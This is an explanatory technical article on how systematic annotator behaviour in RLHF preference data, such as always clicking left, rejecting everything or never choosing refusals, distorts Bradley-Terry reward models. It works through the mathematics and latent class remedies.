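# Systematic annotator behaviour in preference data and the choice models used to learn rewards from it

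## Pairwise labels, the Bradley-Terry model and three kinds of fixed response

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that scores a response to a prompt. Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard procedure for shaping a chatbot's behaviour after it has learned to produce text. People compare responses, the reward model learns from these comparisons to predict which responses people prefer, and the chatbot then learns to produce responses that score well.

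The people who compare the responses are called annotators. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual statistical treatment of their labels, assumes that every annotator weighs both responses and tends to choose the better one, with some random error. Some annotators instead follow a fixed rule. They always pick the response on the left, reject everything, or never choose a certain kind of answer. Economists and transport researchers found the same behaviour in surveys well before anyone trained a chatbot on such comparisons, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

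### From labels to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes a typical comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The user prefers the second answer, and the dataset records the prompt, the winner and the loser. Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

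Professional labelling adds graded choices and repeated judgements. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators, from a pool of more than 6,400, judge each of about 40,000 samples. Annotators chose one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or a seventh option, "Neither response is valid". They could not rate the responses as equally good. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the dataset's predecessor, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) explain that they left this option out to discourage annotators from staying neutral and make them look harder at small differences.

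The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, it sets the probability that an annotator prefers the first at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. With $n$ labelled pairs, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser of each, training looks for the reward function that maximises the log-likelihood

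$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big).$$

In practice $r$ is a pretrained language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training on each label raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability that the current scores gave to the opposite outcome, so unexpected labels change the scores most.

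The logistic formula follows from an account of choice that economists call a random utility model. Suppose the annotator's impression of each response is its reward plus an error, $U_1 = r_1 + \varepsilon_1$ and $U_2 = r_2 + \varepsilon_2$, and the annotator picks the larger. Let the errors be independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. Write $d$ for $r_1 - r_2$. If $\varepsilon_1$ happens to equal $t$, the first response wins whenever $\varepsilon_2$ is below $t + d$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-(t+d)})$. Averaging over all values of $t$ gives

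$$P(U_1 > U_2) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t} \exp\!\big(-e^{-t}(1 + e^{-d})\big)\, dt = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},$$

which is the Bradley-Terry probability. Errors with a normal distribution would lead to a close relative, the Thurstone model.

When the "players" are chatbot responses, the source of the error is less obvious. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give one explanation in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Every response has a fixed true utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response and always picks the one with the higher total. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the differences between those biases are independent draws from one logistic distribution, for all prompts and responses. An annotator who always picks the left response violates that condition, because their bias favours the same side in every comparison.

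In the Bradley-Terry model, choice probabilities depend only on the difference between rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability, so no number of pairwise labels can recover the overall level of the rewards. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, notes that two judges can make identical choices even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. The labels don't determine the unit of measurement either. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that doubling both the reward gap and the scale of the noise leaves the probabilities unchanged. Analysts therefore fix the zero and the unit by convention. The missing zero matters for annotators who reject everything, because their complaint is about the overall level, which pairwise labels can't show.

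### Many annotators, one reward

The log-likelihood above has no index for the annotator, so ten thousand labels enter it the same way whether they came from one person or ten thousand. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes this as the classical assumption that all annotators share a single latent reward function.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, write down what happens when the assumption is false. They give each annotator $i$ a separate utility function and a separate Bradley-Terry probability $P_i$. Training on pooled labels then depends on the annotators only through their average, which for $m$ annotators is

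$$\bar P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{P_1(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) + \dots + P_m(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)}{m},$$

and the reward model has to match that average with differences of one score. Sometimes it cannot. In an example of theirs with three responses, the pooled annotators prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each time with probability 2/3. Each preference calls for a score difference of $\log 2$. Added up around the circle, those differences come to $3\log 2$, whereas the differences of any single score around a circle must come to zero. More labels would not help, and neither would a larger network.

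Pooling labels does little harm when annotators share a reward and differ only in independent errors, because the errors average out. A rule that favours one kind of response biases labels in the same direction every time, so collecting more labels from the same people does not reduce the bias.

Developers filter labels, but mostly one task at a time. In both HelpSteer datasets, the teams keep the three labels for each task that agree most closely, average them, and discard the task if those three still differ by more than two grades. If an annotator marks the left response "much better" every time, and other labels are available to use instead, the filter drops this annotator's label on tasks where colleagues favour the right response and keeps it where they favour the left. The filter can therefore improve a task's average without anyone noticing that the annotator never read the responses.

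### Always choosing, always rejecting, avoiding

A fixed-response annotator labels some or all comparisons by a rule, regardless of the options' merits. An ordinary annotator's labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the reward we want to learn. We distinguish three kinds of rule.

Always-choose behaviour means selecting one kind of option, or one screen position, every time it is offered, as when an annotator clicks the left response in every comparison. Always-reject behaviour means turning down everything on offer, as when an annotator answers "neither is good" to pair after pair. Economists call this serial nonparticipation, and in their surveys it usually means always choosing the status quo, the option that leaves things as they are. Avoidance means never selecting one kind of option but choosing in the ordinary way among the rest. For example, an annotator might never prefer a refusal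 (a response in which the chatbot declines to do what the user asked) but weigh other responses with care.

A forced choice between two options blurs these distinctions, because choosing one option there is the same act as rejecting the other. "Always left" is also "never right". If every pair consisted of one refusal and one real answer, "never a refusal" and "always the real answer" would produce identical labels. A third kind of response separates them. Compare an annotator who avoids refusals with one who always picks the long answer, when the responses are refusals, short answers and long answers:

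| Pair on offer | Avoids refusals | Always chooses the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and short answer | Short answer every time | Depends on the merits |
| Refusal and long answer | Long answer every time | Long answer every time |
| Short answer and long answer | Depends on the merits | Long answer every time |

With enough labels from each person, we can distinguish the two annotators using the first and last rows, but not the middle one. When both responses are refusals, the avoider has to break the rule by choosing one, and we don't know what that label means.

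Always-reject behaviour is invisible in forced-choice data, because an annotator who finds both responses worthless must still choose one, and the dataset records that choice as a preference. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) makes the general point that a winning label shows that a response beat its rival, but both may still be unacceptable. The behaviour becomes visible only where the interface offers an option such as "neither", a tie or the status quo.

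People often decline to pick a winner when they have that option. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of votes on pairs of chatbot answers, 17.0% of votes were "both are bad" and another 18.7% were ties. The paper interprets a "both are bad" vote as a sign that neither answer met the voter's threshold. But these are shares of votes, not voters, so a few voters who reject every pair could produce the same total as many voters who each reject a sixth of the pairs they see. Even when people can decline, they sometimes pick a winner from two unacceptable answers. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation of language models, they did so in 53% of the comparisons where both responses contained hallucinations (made-up content).

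How a dataset handles "neither" labels matters as much as whether annotators can give them. In HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues remove every sample that has even one "Neither response is valid" label. If an annotator always gave that label, every sample they labelled would be removed, and the remaining data would contain none of their labels. If they rejected everything on only one topic, the dataset would lose pairs on that topic. Ties are often kept instead. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the common fix of counting a tie as half a win and half a loss, since the plain Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for ties. The labels of an annotator who always declares a tie then stay in the data, and each one counts as evidence that the two responses are equally good.

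### Rules about position and rules about content

An annotator who chooses by screen position ignores the content of the responses. If the software places responses at random, an annotator who always clicks left picks the better response half the time. Random placement keeps these labels from favouring one kind of response, but they still carry no information about quality.

Totals across all annotators are a poor way to detect position bias. In HelpSteer2, annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that either stronger models happened to supply more of the second responses or the response people read last makes more of an impression. An even split is also inconclusive. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that, with randomised positions, people preferred the second response almost exactly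 half the time, but ten annotators who always click left and ten who always click right would produce the same result.

Showing the same pair again with the sides swapped is a better test, because anyone who always clicks left will contradict themselves. *PARIKSHA* repeated 10% of its comparisons this way and found that annotators were more than 90% consistent on average, so clicking by position cannot have been common there.

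An annotator who follows a fixed rule about content passes the swap test perfectly. For example, an annotator who never picks a refusal rejects it whether it appears on the left or the right. These labels look like those of a person with firm, stable views, and fitting the Bradley-Terry model to them lowers the estimated reward for refusals.

Research on transport surveys has a similar divide. In *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, Hess, Rose and Polak (2010) call it non-trading when a respondent picks the same alternative in every choice task. They find it mostly where the alternatives have names, such as car and bus. It is much rarer with unnamed alternatives, where respondents who do it often stick to the first because they read from left to right. "Response 1" and "Response 2" are unnamed alternatives in this sense, so a chatbot annotator who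 follows a rule about content will not press the same button every time. To find such a rule, an analyst first has to sort the responses into kinds that might matter, such as refusals and long answers, and will miss the rule if they don't think of the right kind.

### Why people answer by rule, and why it matters

Hess and colleagues sort the explanations for non-trading into three types. Some respondents have an extreme but sincere preference. For example, they would give up the car for a good enough bus, but the survey never offers one. Others repeat one answer to get to the end because they are bored, tired or confused. A third group answers strategically or in protest. Opponents of road tolls, for instance, may reject every tolled road however much time it saves, some of them hoping to influence policy.

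Any of these could produce the same labels from a chatbot annotator. A person who never picks a refusal may honestly find refusals useless, perhaps because they only saw refusals of harmless questions. They may always pick the response that attempts an answer because it gets them through the queue quickly. Or they may think chatbots refuse too often and be using their labels to tell the developer so.

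The Bradley-Terry model can accurately describe the sincere annotator. Its probabilities never reach 100%, but at a reward difference of 4, an ordinary annotator has about an 83% chance of making the same choice ten times out of ten. A short run of identical answers is therefore weak evidence that someone is following a rule. Hess and colleagues conclude that data from sincere respondents belong in the model, because leaving them out selects the sample by the preferences one wants to measure. Shortcut answers should stay out, because they don't come from weighing the options. Protest answers are a harder case. They express a real opinion, but about tolls in general rather than the value of a particular saving of time. Whether a developer should count the equivalent opinion about refusals depends on what the reward model is for.

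Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, make a similar argument about annotation in general. They would exclude or give less weight to answers that don't reflect an opinion, repair the questions or screen the annotators where the measurement failed, and train on genuine preferences. They also consider the objection that a richer noise model, with separate parameters for each annotator, could account for all of this. They agree that such models exist but argue that the kinds of response need different treatment, which a single noise distribution cannot provide. That seems right for fixed responses. A parameter for each annotator can capture how strongly someone leans away from refusals, but it will be the same whether the person means it, is bored or is protesting.

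Their tests are of limited help here because most of them look for inconsistency. A check on presentation order will catch an annotator who always clicks left, but not one who follows a consistent rule about content. By their own account, consistency checks also miss annotators who steadily read "helpful" in a way the developer did not intend. Hess and colleagues think it is generally impossible to tell the explanations apart without asking respondents how they approached the task. Some labelling projects already collect similar information. HelpSteer3, for example, required annotators to justify every label in one or two sentences. A justification that discusses the two responses is at least evidence against boredom, though a protester could write one just as easily.

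## What the Bradley-Terry fit does with fixed responses

The effect of a fixed rule on the learned reward depends on the share of annotators who follow the rule and how often it selects the better response, not on the annotators' motives. Unless a number of labels is given, the calculations below assume unlimited labels, so errors in the learned reward don't come from a shortage of data.

### One pair of responses

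Take one prompt and two responses whose true rewards differ by $d$. A share $\varepsilon$ of the annotators follows a rule, and the rule selects the better response with probability $q$. Everyone else is an ordinary annotator and picks the better response with probability $\sigma(d)$. If all annotators label equally often, the share of labels that favour the better response is

$$P = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(d) + \varepsilon q.$$

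Statisticians call this kind of mixture contamination. With only one pair to fit, the Bradley-Terry model can match $P$ exactly. The fitted gap is then the log odds of $P$, the logarithm of the ratio between labels for the better response and labels against it:

$$\hat d = \log \frac{P}{1-P}.$$

Suppose the true gap is 1, so that ordinary annotators choose the better response 73.1% of the time. Now let 20% of annotators always choose the worse one, as could happen if the better response is a sensible refusal and these annotators never pick refusals. Then $q = 0$, $P = 0.8 \times 0.731 = 0.585$, and the fitted gap is 0.34. This is about a third of the true gap, even though 80% of annotators behave exactly as the model assumes.

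With more rule-followers the order reverses. That happens when $P$ falls below one half, which means

$$\varepsilon > 1 - \frac{1}{2\sigma(d)}.$$

The threshold falls as the true gap narrows, from about 32% at a gap of 1 to 9% at a gap of 0.2. Even very large gaps reverse once half of the annotators follow the rule. The rule also limits how large the fitted gap can be. If 20% of annotators always choose the worse response, the better one can win at most 80% of the labels, so its fitted lead cannot exceed $\log 4$, or 1.39, however good it is.

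As long as the software places responses at random, annotators who always click left do less damage, because for them $q = 1/2$. With 20% of them and a true gap of 1, $P$ is 0.685 and the fitted gap is 0.78. This kind of contamination can't reverse the order, because

$$P - \tfrac12 = (1-\varepsilon)\big(\sigma(d) - \tfrac12\big),$$

which is positive whenever $d$ is positive, unless everyone clicks left. It does squeeze large gaps more than small ones. A true gap of 4 shrinks to 2.05, roughly half, whereas a gap of 1 loses less than a quarter. Left-clicking is therefore not a harmless change of unit: a reward model trained on such labels understates how much worse the worst responses are.

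Random placement matters here. If the better response always appeared on the left, the same 20% would push the fitted gap up to 1.29.

### Annotators who reject everything

How always-reject annotators affect the fitted gap depends on the interface and on how the developer treats "neither" labels. The table is based on a true gap of 1 and a pool in which 20% of annotators would reject everything if they could.

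| What happens with the 20% | Labels for the better response | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| They answer "neither" and the developer drops those labels | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| They answer "neither" and the developer counts half a win for each side | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| They must choose, and click left | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| They must choose, and weigh the two like ordinary annotators | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| They must choose, and always take the worse response | 58.5% | 0.34 |

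Dropping the "neither" labels gives the correct gap only for the remaining annotators. Suppose the 20% who gave those labels had a real preference between the two bad responses, equally strong but in the opposite direction. If their preferences were included, 63.9% of labels would favour the better response, for a gap of 0.57. Dropping the "neither" labels would hide that disagreement and leave the gap at 1.00.

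HelpSteer3 discards every sample that any annotator labels "neither". If 5% of annotators always gave that answer, and each sample went to three to five annotators picked at random, this rule would delete between 14% and 23% of the samples.

Forcing annotators to choose keeps the data but makes it hard to interpret. The last three rows of the table describe annotators who all think both responses are worthless, yet the fitted gap ranges from 0.34 to 1.00 depending on how they pick one.

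### Avoidance with three options

The Bradley-Terry model always fits the labels for a single pair, and the only problem is that the fitted reward gap is wrong. When there are three or more options, avoidance can produce labels that no set of rewards fits.

Suppose three responses to a prompt, A, B and C, have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose also that 30% of annotators never choose C but choose between A and B in the ordinary way, while the other 70% compare every pair in the ordinary way.

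| Pair | Share among ordinary annotators | Share among all annotators | True log odds | Pooled log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 73.1% | 73.1% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| C over B | 73.1% | 51.2% | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| C over A | 88.1% | 61.7% | 2.000 | 0.475 |

In a Bradley-Terry model, log odds are differences between rewards, so C's lead over A must equal C's lead over B plus B's lead over A. The true values satisfy this, because 1 + 1 = 2. For the pooled values, the sum is 0.047 + 1.000 = 1.047, more than twice the 0.475 in the last row, so no set of scores, one per response, can reproduce all three shares.

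The pooled log odds around the circle (B over A, A over C, C over B) add up to 1.000 − 0.475 + 0.047 = 0.572 instead of zero. Dong and colleagues prove that, if the rewards stay within certain bounds, the part of the training loss that no reward function can remove grows at least with the square of such sums. Unlike in their three-way example, the majorities here give a consistent ranking, in which C beats B and both beat A, so a developer who checked only for cycles among majorities would not detect the problem.

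Training on equal numbers of the three pairs still produces rewards, with A at 0, B at 0.79 and C at 0.66. B ranks first, although 51% of all annotators and 73% of ordinary ones choose C over B. The fit also underestimates how often B beats A. Every annotator compares those two in the ordinary way, and B wins 73.1% of the time in the data, but the fitted rewards predict 68.8%.

### Why the fit ranks B first

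A theorem by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explains the ranking. They study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as an annotator's private rule. They prove that, when all pairs are equally common and the model can give each option any score, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average probability of beating the others.

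The proof starts from the fact that at the best fit, a small change in any one score no longer improves the likelihood. Setting the derivative for option $a$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} P(a \succ c).$$

The left side is the total number of wins that the fitted scores predict for $a$, counting one comparison with each rival. The right side is the number of wins $a$ has in the labels. The fit therefore matches every option's total, even when it can't match the result of every pair. An option with a higher score than another also has a higher predicted total, because it is predicted to do better against every third option and to win more than half of the direct comparisons between the two. Ranking by score is therefore the same as ranking by total wins.

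In the example, B wins 73.1% of comparisons with A and 48.8% of those with C, an average of 61.0%. C wins 51.2% against B and 61.7% against A, an average of 56.4%. A's average is 32.6%. C beats B directly but ranks second because it wins less often against A than B does. The avoiders withhold their votes from C against both A and B, but they don't withhold them from B against A.

The fit can therefore misrank two responses even when most labels comparing them are correct. With these rewards, the fit ranks B above C once avoiders make up 26% of annotators, but C keeps its majority over B in direct comparisons until the share reaches 32%.

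Left-clickers don't cause this problem if placement is random, because they pull every pairwise probability towards one half by the same proportion, which leaves the order of the Borda counts unchanged. Siththaranjan and colleagues show more generally that if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option, then under mild conditions the fitted ranking agrees with the ranking by average utility. Avoidance doesn't meet that condition because it affects only one kind of option.

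The theorem also gives protesters a reason to follow a rule. Voting theorists have long known that a voter may gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have the same incentive. An annotator whose reward for B is only 0.2 higher than for C would ordinarily still pick C over B 45% of the time. If they never pick C, they remove all of those wins, plus every win C would have had against A.

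### The fit depends on which pairs people compared

The Borda result assumes that all pairs of responses are equally common, which is rarely true of real datasets. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe what the fit converges to in general. They show that the training loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over pairs of responses, of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual choice probability and the one the rewards imply. This divergence is a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data.

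If some set of rewards reproduces every choice probability, all the mismatches can be zero at once and the weights don't matter. Otherwise training has to trade one pair's error against another's, and it favours accuracy on common pairs. The same annotators, with the same 30% avoiding C, then yield different rewards for different selections of pairs:

| Pairs in the data | A | B | C | Ranked first |
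|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 0 | 0.789 | 0.663 | B |
| A with B, A with C | 0 | 1.000 | 0.475 | B |
| A with B, B with C | 0 | 1.000 | 1.047 | C |
| A with C, B with C | 0 | 0.428 | 0.475 | C |

When the data include only two of the three pairs, the model fits them perfectly, so a good fit isn't evidence that annotators are ordinary. When the data include all three, C ranks above B only if the B and C pair is compared about five times as often as each of the other pairs. Annotators' preferences are the same in every row, so the developer's choice of which responses to show together determines which one the chatbot learns to produce.

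Dropping "neither" labels can also change the selection. People are more likely to reject both responses when both are weak, as A and B are in this example. If dropping these labels removed every comparison between A and B, the data would match the last row of the table, and B's estimated lead over A would fall to 0.43.

More data does not remove the error that comes from fitting a Bradley-Terry model to preferences it cannot reproduce. Pukdee and colleagues tested this on artificial preferences that no Bradley-Terry model could reproduce, but for which they knew the best approximation. When they increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072, the typical error of the learned rewards, measured against that approximation, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell only from 10.2 percentage points to 6.6, whereas it fell to 2.8 when the preferences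 did follow a Bradley-Terry model.

### Options that nobody chooses

In the cases so far, some annotators have been willing to choose C. If no label favours C, the fit has no finite reward estimate for it. Suppose B beats C in every comparison. A reward gap of 5 gives B a 99.3% probability of winning each comparison, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%. Widening the gap always raises the likelihood, so no finite gap maximises it and the estimate for C goes to minus infinity.

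The same happens whenever one group of options never beats any option outside it. Estimates stay finite only if, for every division of the options into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. An option that always wins also violates this condition, and its estimate goes to plus infinity.

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the plain loss may have no minimum, and they add a penalty on large scores to guarantee one. The penalty is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of the squared scores, where the developer sets $\lambda$. It keeps the scores finite, but they then depend heavily on $\lambda$. For a pair in which one option always wins, the same labels give a score gap of 3.9 when $\lambda$ is 0.01, 5.8 when it is 0.001, and 7.8 when it is 0.0001. Stopping training early has a similar effect, except that the scores depend on the number of training steps instead of $\lambda$.

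In a large dataset, at least one ordinary annotator will usually have picked any given kind of response, but rare kinds are more likely to have no wins. Suppose refusals appear in just ten comparisons, each judged by a different annotator, and a refusal's true reward is 1 below its rival's. If all the annotators are ordinary, the chance that refusals lose all ten is about 4%. If 30% of annotators never choose a refusal, it is about 12%. Fitting a separate model to each annotator makes the problem common, because the labels from an annotator who always avoids a kind of response contain no wins for it. The estimated reward for that kind then diverges, however many labels the annotator gives.

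### When the model can't see what annotators avoid

All of this assumes that the reward model can distinguish the avoided kind of response from the rest. If it cannot, it lowers the reward for other features that tend to occur with that kind, such as short length in the case of refusals, which are often short.

Suppose 40% of short responses are refusals and no long responses are. Ordinary annotators in this example are indifferent to everything, so they pick either response half the time. Another 30% of annotators never choose a refusal and are otherwise indifferent too. Nobody cares about length. Now take comparisons between a long response and a short one. When the short one is a refusal, the long one wins 65% of the time: 35 points from ordinary annotators and 30 from avoiders. When the short one is a real answer, the long one wins 50%. The average over both cases is

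$$0.4 \times 0.65 + 0.6 \times 0.50 = 0.56.$$

A reward model whose only input is length will match that average by giving long responses a bonus of $\log(0.56/0.44)$, or 0.24. A short, correct answer then scores 0.24 lower than a long one because other short responses were refusals. A chatbot trained on this reward would learn to write longer responses, though no annotator asked for them. If the model could recognise refusals, it would lower their reward by 0.62 and give length no weight.

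Dong and colleagues describe the general mechanism, though their paper does not discuss length. A reward model converts each response into a list of numerical features and computes a reward from them, so two responses with the same features must get the same reward. At best, the model can match the average choice probability over all responses with the same features, as in the calculation above.

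A large language model can surely tell a refusal from an answer, so this exact case is unlikely in practice. The mechanism matters more for kinds of response that are hard to recognise, such as those with a condescending tone or a subtle factual error, and for kinds too rare in the training data for the model to learn.

Finer features can also introduce error. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss into one part that comes from features too coarse to separate responses and another that comes from preferences no single score can fit. Under a mild assumption, their lower bound on the first part falls as the features become finer, while their bound on the second part rises. In the example with A, B and C, a model that couldn't tell B from C wouldn't have to fit the three inconsistent log odds. On artificial data and three real preference datasets, the total loss was often lowest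 at an intermediate level of detail. A more capable model can stop attributing annotators' dislike of refusals to length, but it still has to give refusals one score for both avoiders and ordinary annotators.

### Counting majorities instead

One response to the Borda problem is to ignore the size of each majority. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, propose collecting several labels for each pair, replacing them with a single majority label, and fitting the Bradley-Terry model as usual. They prove that the fitted scores rank options by how many rivals each one beats, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the example, C beats both rivals, B beats one and A beats none, so the fit recovers the true order.

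The repair is fragile, though, because C's majority over B is only 51.2%. With five labels on that pair, the majority label favours C only about 52% of the time, and getting it right 95% of the time would take nearly 5,000 labels. Once avoiders exceed 32%, the majority itself favours B.

Xiao and colleagues also argue that standard practice is safer than the Borda theorem suggests. If only one annotator labels each pair, every observed share is 0 or 1, and they prove that the ordinary fit then ranks a response first if it beats all the others. But the winner according to these labels need not be the winner according to most annotators, because the single label on B and C comes from an avoider 30% of the time. A reward model also learns from many prompts at once, so if B and C stand for kinds of response, it averages over thousands of similar comparisons, and the fit again depends on the pooled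 shares.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, raise a different objection. They want the reward model to reflect the population's average utility, and they give an example with two types of user in which the standard fit ranks two options in the wrong order. A baseline option has utility 0 for everyone. A second option has utility 1 for 70% of users and $-M$ for the other 30%. With $M = 10$, the average utility of the second option is $0.7 - 3 = -2.3$, so the population would be better off with the baseline. But the second option is preferred in 51.2% of comparisons and gets a fitted reward of 0.05. Increasing $M$ lowers the average without limit but barely changes the fit.

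The 51.2% matches the figure for C over B because in both examples 70% of people have a gap of 1 in favour of the option and 30% practically never choose it. The examples differ in why the 30% avoid it. If they are following a rule unrelated to quality, the correct gap is 1 and the fitted value of 0.05 is far too low. If they sincerely and strongly dislike the option, the average gap is far below zero and 0.05 is too high. The labels alone are not enough to determine which correction is right.

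Aouad and colleagues trace the error to how the fit weights people. When utility is a weighted sum of features and the feature differences between paired responses are normally distributed, the fit recovers a weighted average of individual preferences. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is largest for someone who wavers and close to zero for someone who always knows what they want. As a person's utilities grow, their weight shrinks at about the same rate, so their influence levels off instead of vanishing. They therefore overstate the effect when they conclude that the most decided users are ignored in the limit. The 30% in the example still pull the fitted reward from 1 down to 0.05.

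Their remedy, the sign estimator, keeps the data and changes the loss function. It looks for the utility function $u$ whose ranking agrees with as many labels as possible, which means maximising the average of

$$(2Y - 1)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(u(x_1) - u(x_2)\big),$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the annotator chose $x_1$ and 0 otherwise. Only the direction of each predicted preference counts, so a label can't push two scores further apart once they are in the right order. The sign function has jumps that ordinary training methods can't handle. The usual smooth substitute, the logistic loss, would simply bring back the Bradley-Terry fit, so Aouad and colleagues use an S-shaped curve instead and make it steeper as training goes on. They report lower error than the standard fit in simulations with artificial users.

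The method recovers the ranking by average utility if individual deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that a deviation in one direction is as likely as an equal deviation in the other. The option with the higher average utility then wins the majority of labels, so following majorities gives that ranking. Many standard models in economics satisfy this symmetry condition, including those in which tastes follow a bell curve.

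The two-type example does not, because with $M = 10$, 70% of users lie 3.3 above the average and 30% lie 7.7 below it. The second option still has a 51.2% majority, so the sign estimator would choose it too, which is wrong by the paper's standard. Avoidance is usually lopsided in this way, since there is seldom an equally large group that always chooses what the avoiders reject. For A, B and C, the sign estimator does restore the true order, but like the Copeland rule, it fails when avoiders exceed 32%.

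Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method, whatever its loss function, can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. Latent class models also use information about which labels came from the same person.

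## Latent class models with rules for what is never chosen

A latent class model sorts annotators into a few groups, each with its own way of choosing. The data don't record anyone's group, so the analyst infers it from each person's labels. One rejection of C is weak evidence that an annotator has a rule against choosing it, because annotators without the rule sometimes reject C too, but they are much less likely to reject it twenty times in a row.

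Economists and transport researchers developed most of these methods for surveys in which each person makes eight or nine choices, often with the status quo as an option. The methods need some adapting for reward models, mainly because annotators may label hundreds of pairs and usually can't decline to choose.

### The likelihood of a person's labels

Let annotator $i$ give the labels $y_{i1}, \dots, y_{iT_i}$. Let class $m$ contain a share $\pi_m$ of all annotators, and let $P_m(y)$ be the probability that a member of class $m$ gives the label $y$. The probability of everything annotator $i$ did is then

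$$L_i = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_m \prod_{t=1}^{T_i} P_m(y_{it}),$$

and the log-likelihood of the dataset is the sum of $\log L_i$ over annotators. The product sits inside the sum because each person stays in one class for all their labels. A model that ignores who gave each label averages over the classes afresh every time.

Suppose again that responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and that 30% of annotators are avoiders, who never choose C. Ordinary annotators choose B over C 26.9% of the time, and avoiders always do. The chance that a randomly chosen annotator chooses B over C all five times is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.269^5 = 0.301$. If each label came from a different randomly chosen annotator, the chance would be $0.488^5 = 0.028$. Five choices of B in a row by the same annotator are therefore about eleven times as common as the pooled rate of 48.8% suggests, and a latent class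 model uses this excess to find the avoiders.

A class can follow a fixed rule instead of a Bradley-Terry model. Hess, Stathopoulos and Daly (2011), in *Allowing for heterogeneous decision rules in discrete choice models*, combine an ordinary class with classes that follow rules such as always taking the cheaper of two car journeys. Under such a rule, a person's sequence of choices has probability 1 if every choice fits the rule and 0 otherwise. The rule has no parameters, so the only new quantity to estimate is the share of people who follow it.

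### Who is probably an avoider

Given the shares and the choice probabilities, Bayes' rule turns a person's labels into a posterior probability of belonging to each class:

$$w_{im} = \frac{\pi_m \prod_t P_m(y_{it})}{\sum_{k} \pi_k \prod_t P_k(y_{it})}.$$

In the example, when an annotator rejects C for B once, the probability that they are an avoider rises from 0.30 to $0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.269) = 0.61$. Each further rejection multiplies the odds by $1/0.269$, or 3.7, and a single choice of C reduces the probability to zero. Comparisons between A and B don't affect it, because the choice probabilities for that pair are the same in both classes.

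These figures depend on what ordinary annotators think of C. If they preferred B to C by 1, they would reject C 73.1% of the time, and each rejection would multiply the odds by only 1.4.

| Rejections of C for B, with no choice of C | Probability of being an avoider if ordinary annotators prefer C by 1 | Probability if they prefer B by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
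| 5 | 0.997 | 0.67 |
| 10 | above 0.9999 | 0.91 |

People who avoid bad responses are therefore hard to spot, unlike those who avoid good ones. This is partly reassuring for reward modelling, because a rule against bad responses at least leaves them ranked below good ones.

### Expectation-maximisation

The posterior requires the shares and rewards, but the analyst needs the posterior to estimate them. Expectation-maximisation (EM) gets around this by alternating between the two:

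1. Guess the class shares and each class's rewards.
2. Calculate every annotator's posterior probability of belonging to each class.
3. Refit each class's rewards to all the labels, weighting each annotator's labels by their probability of belonging to that class.
4. Set each class's share to the average of its posterior probabilities.
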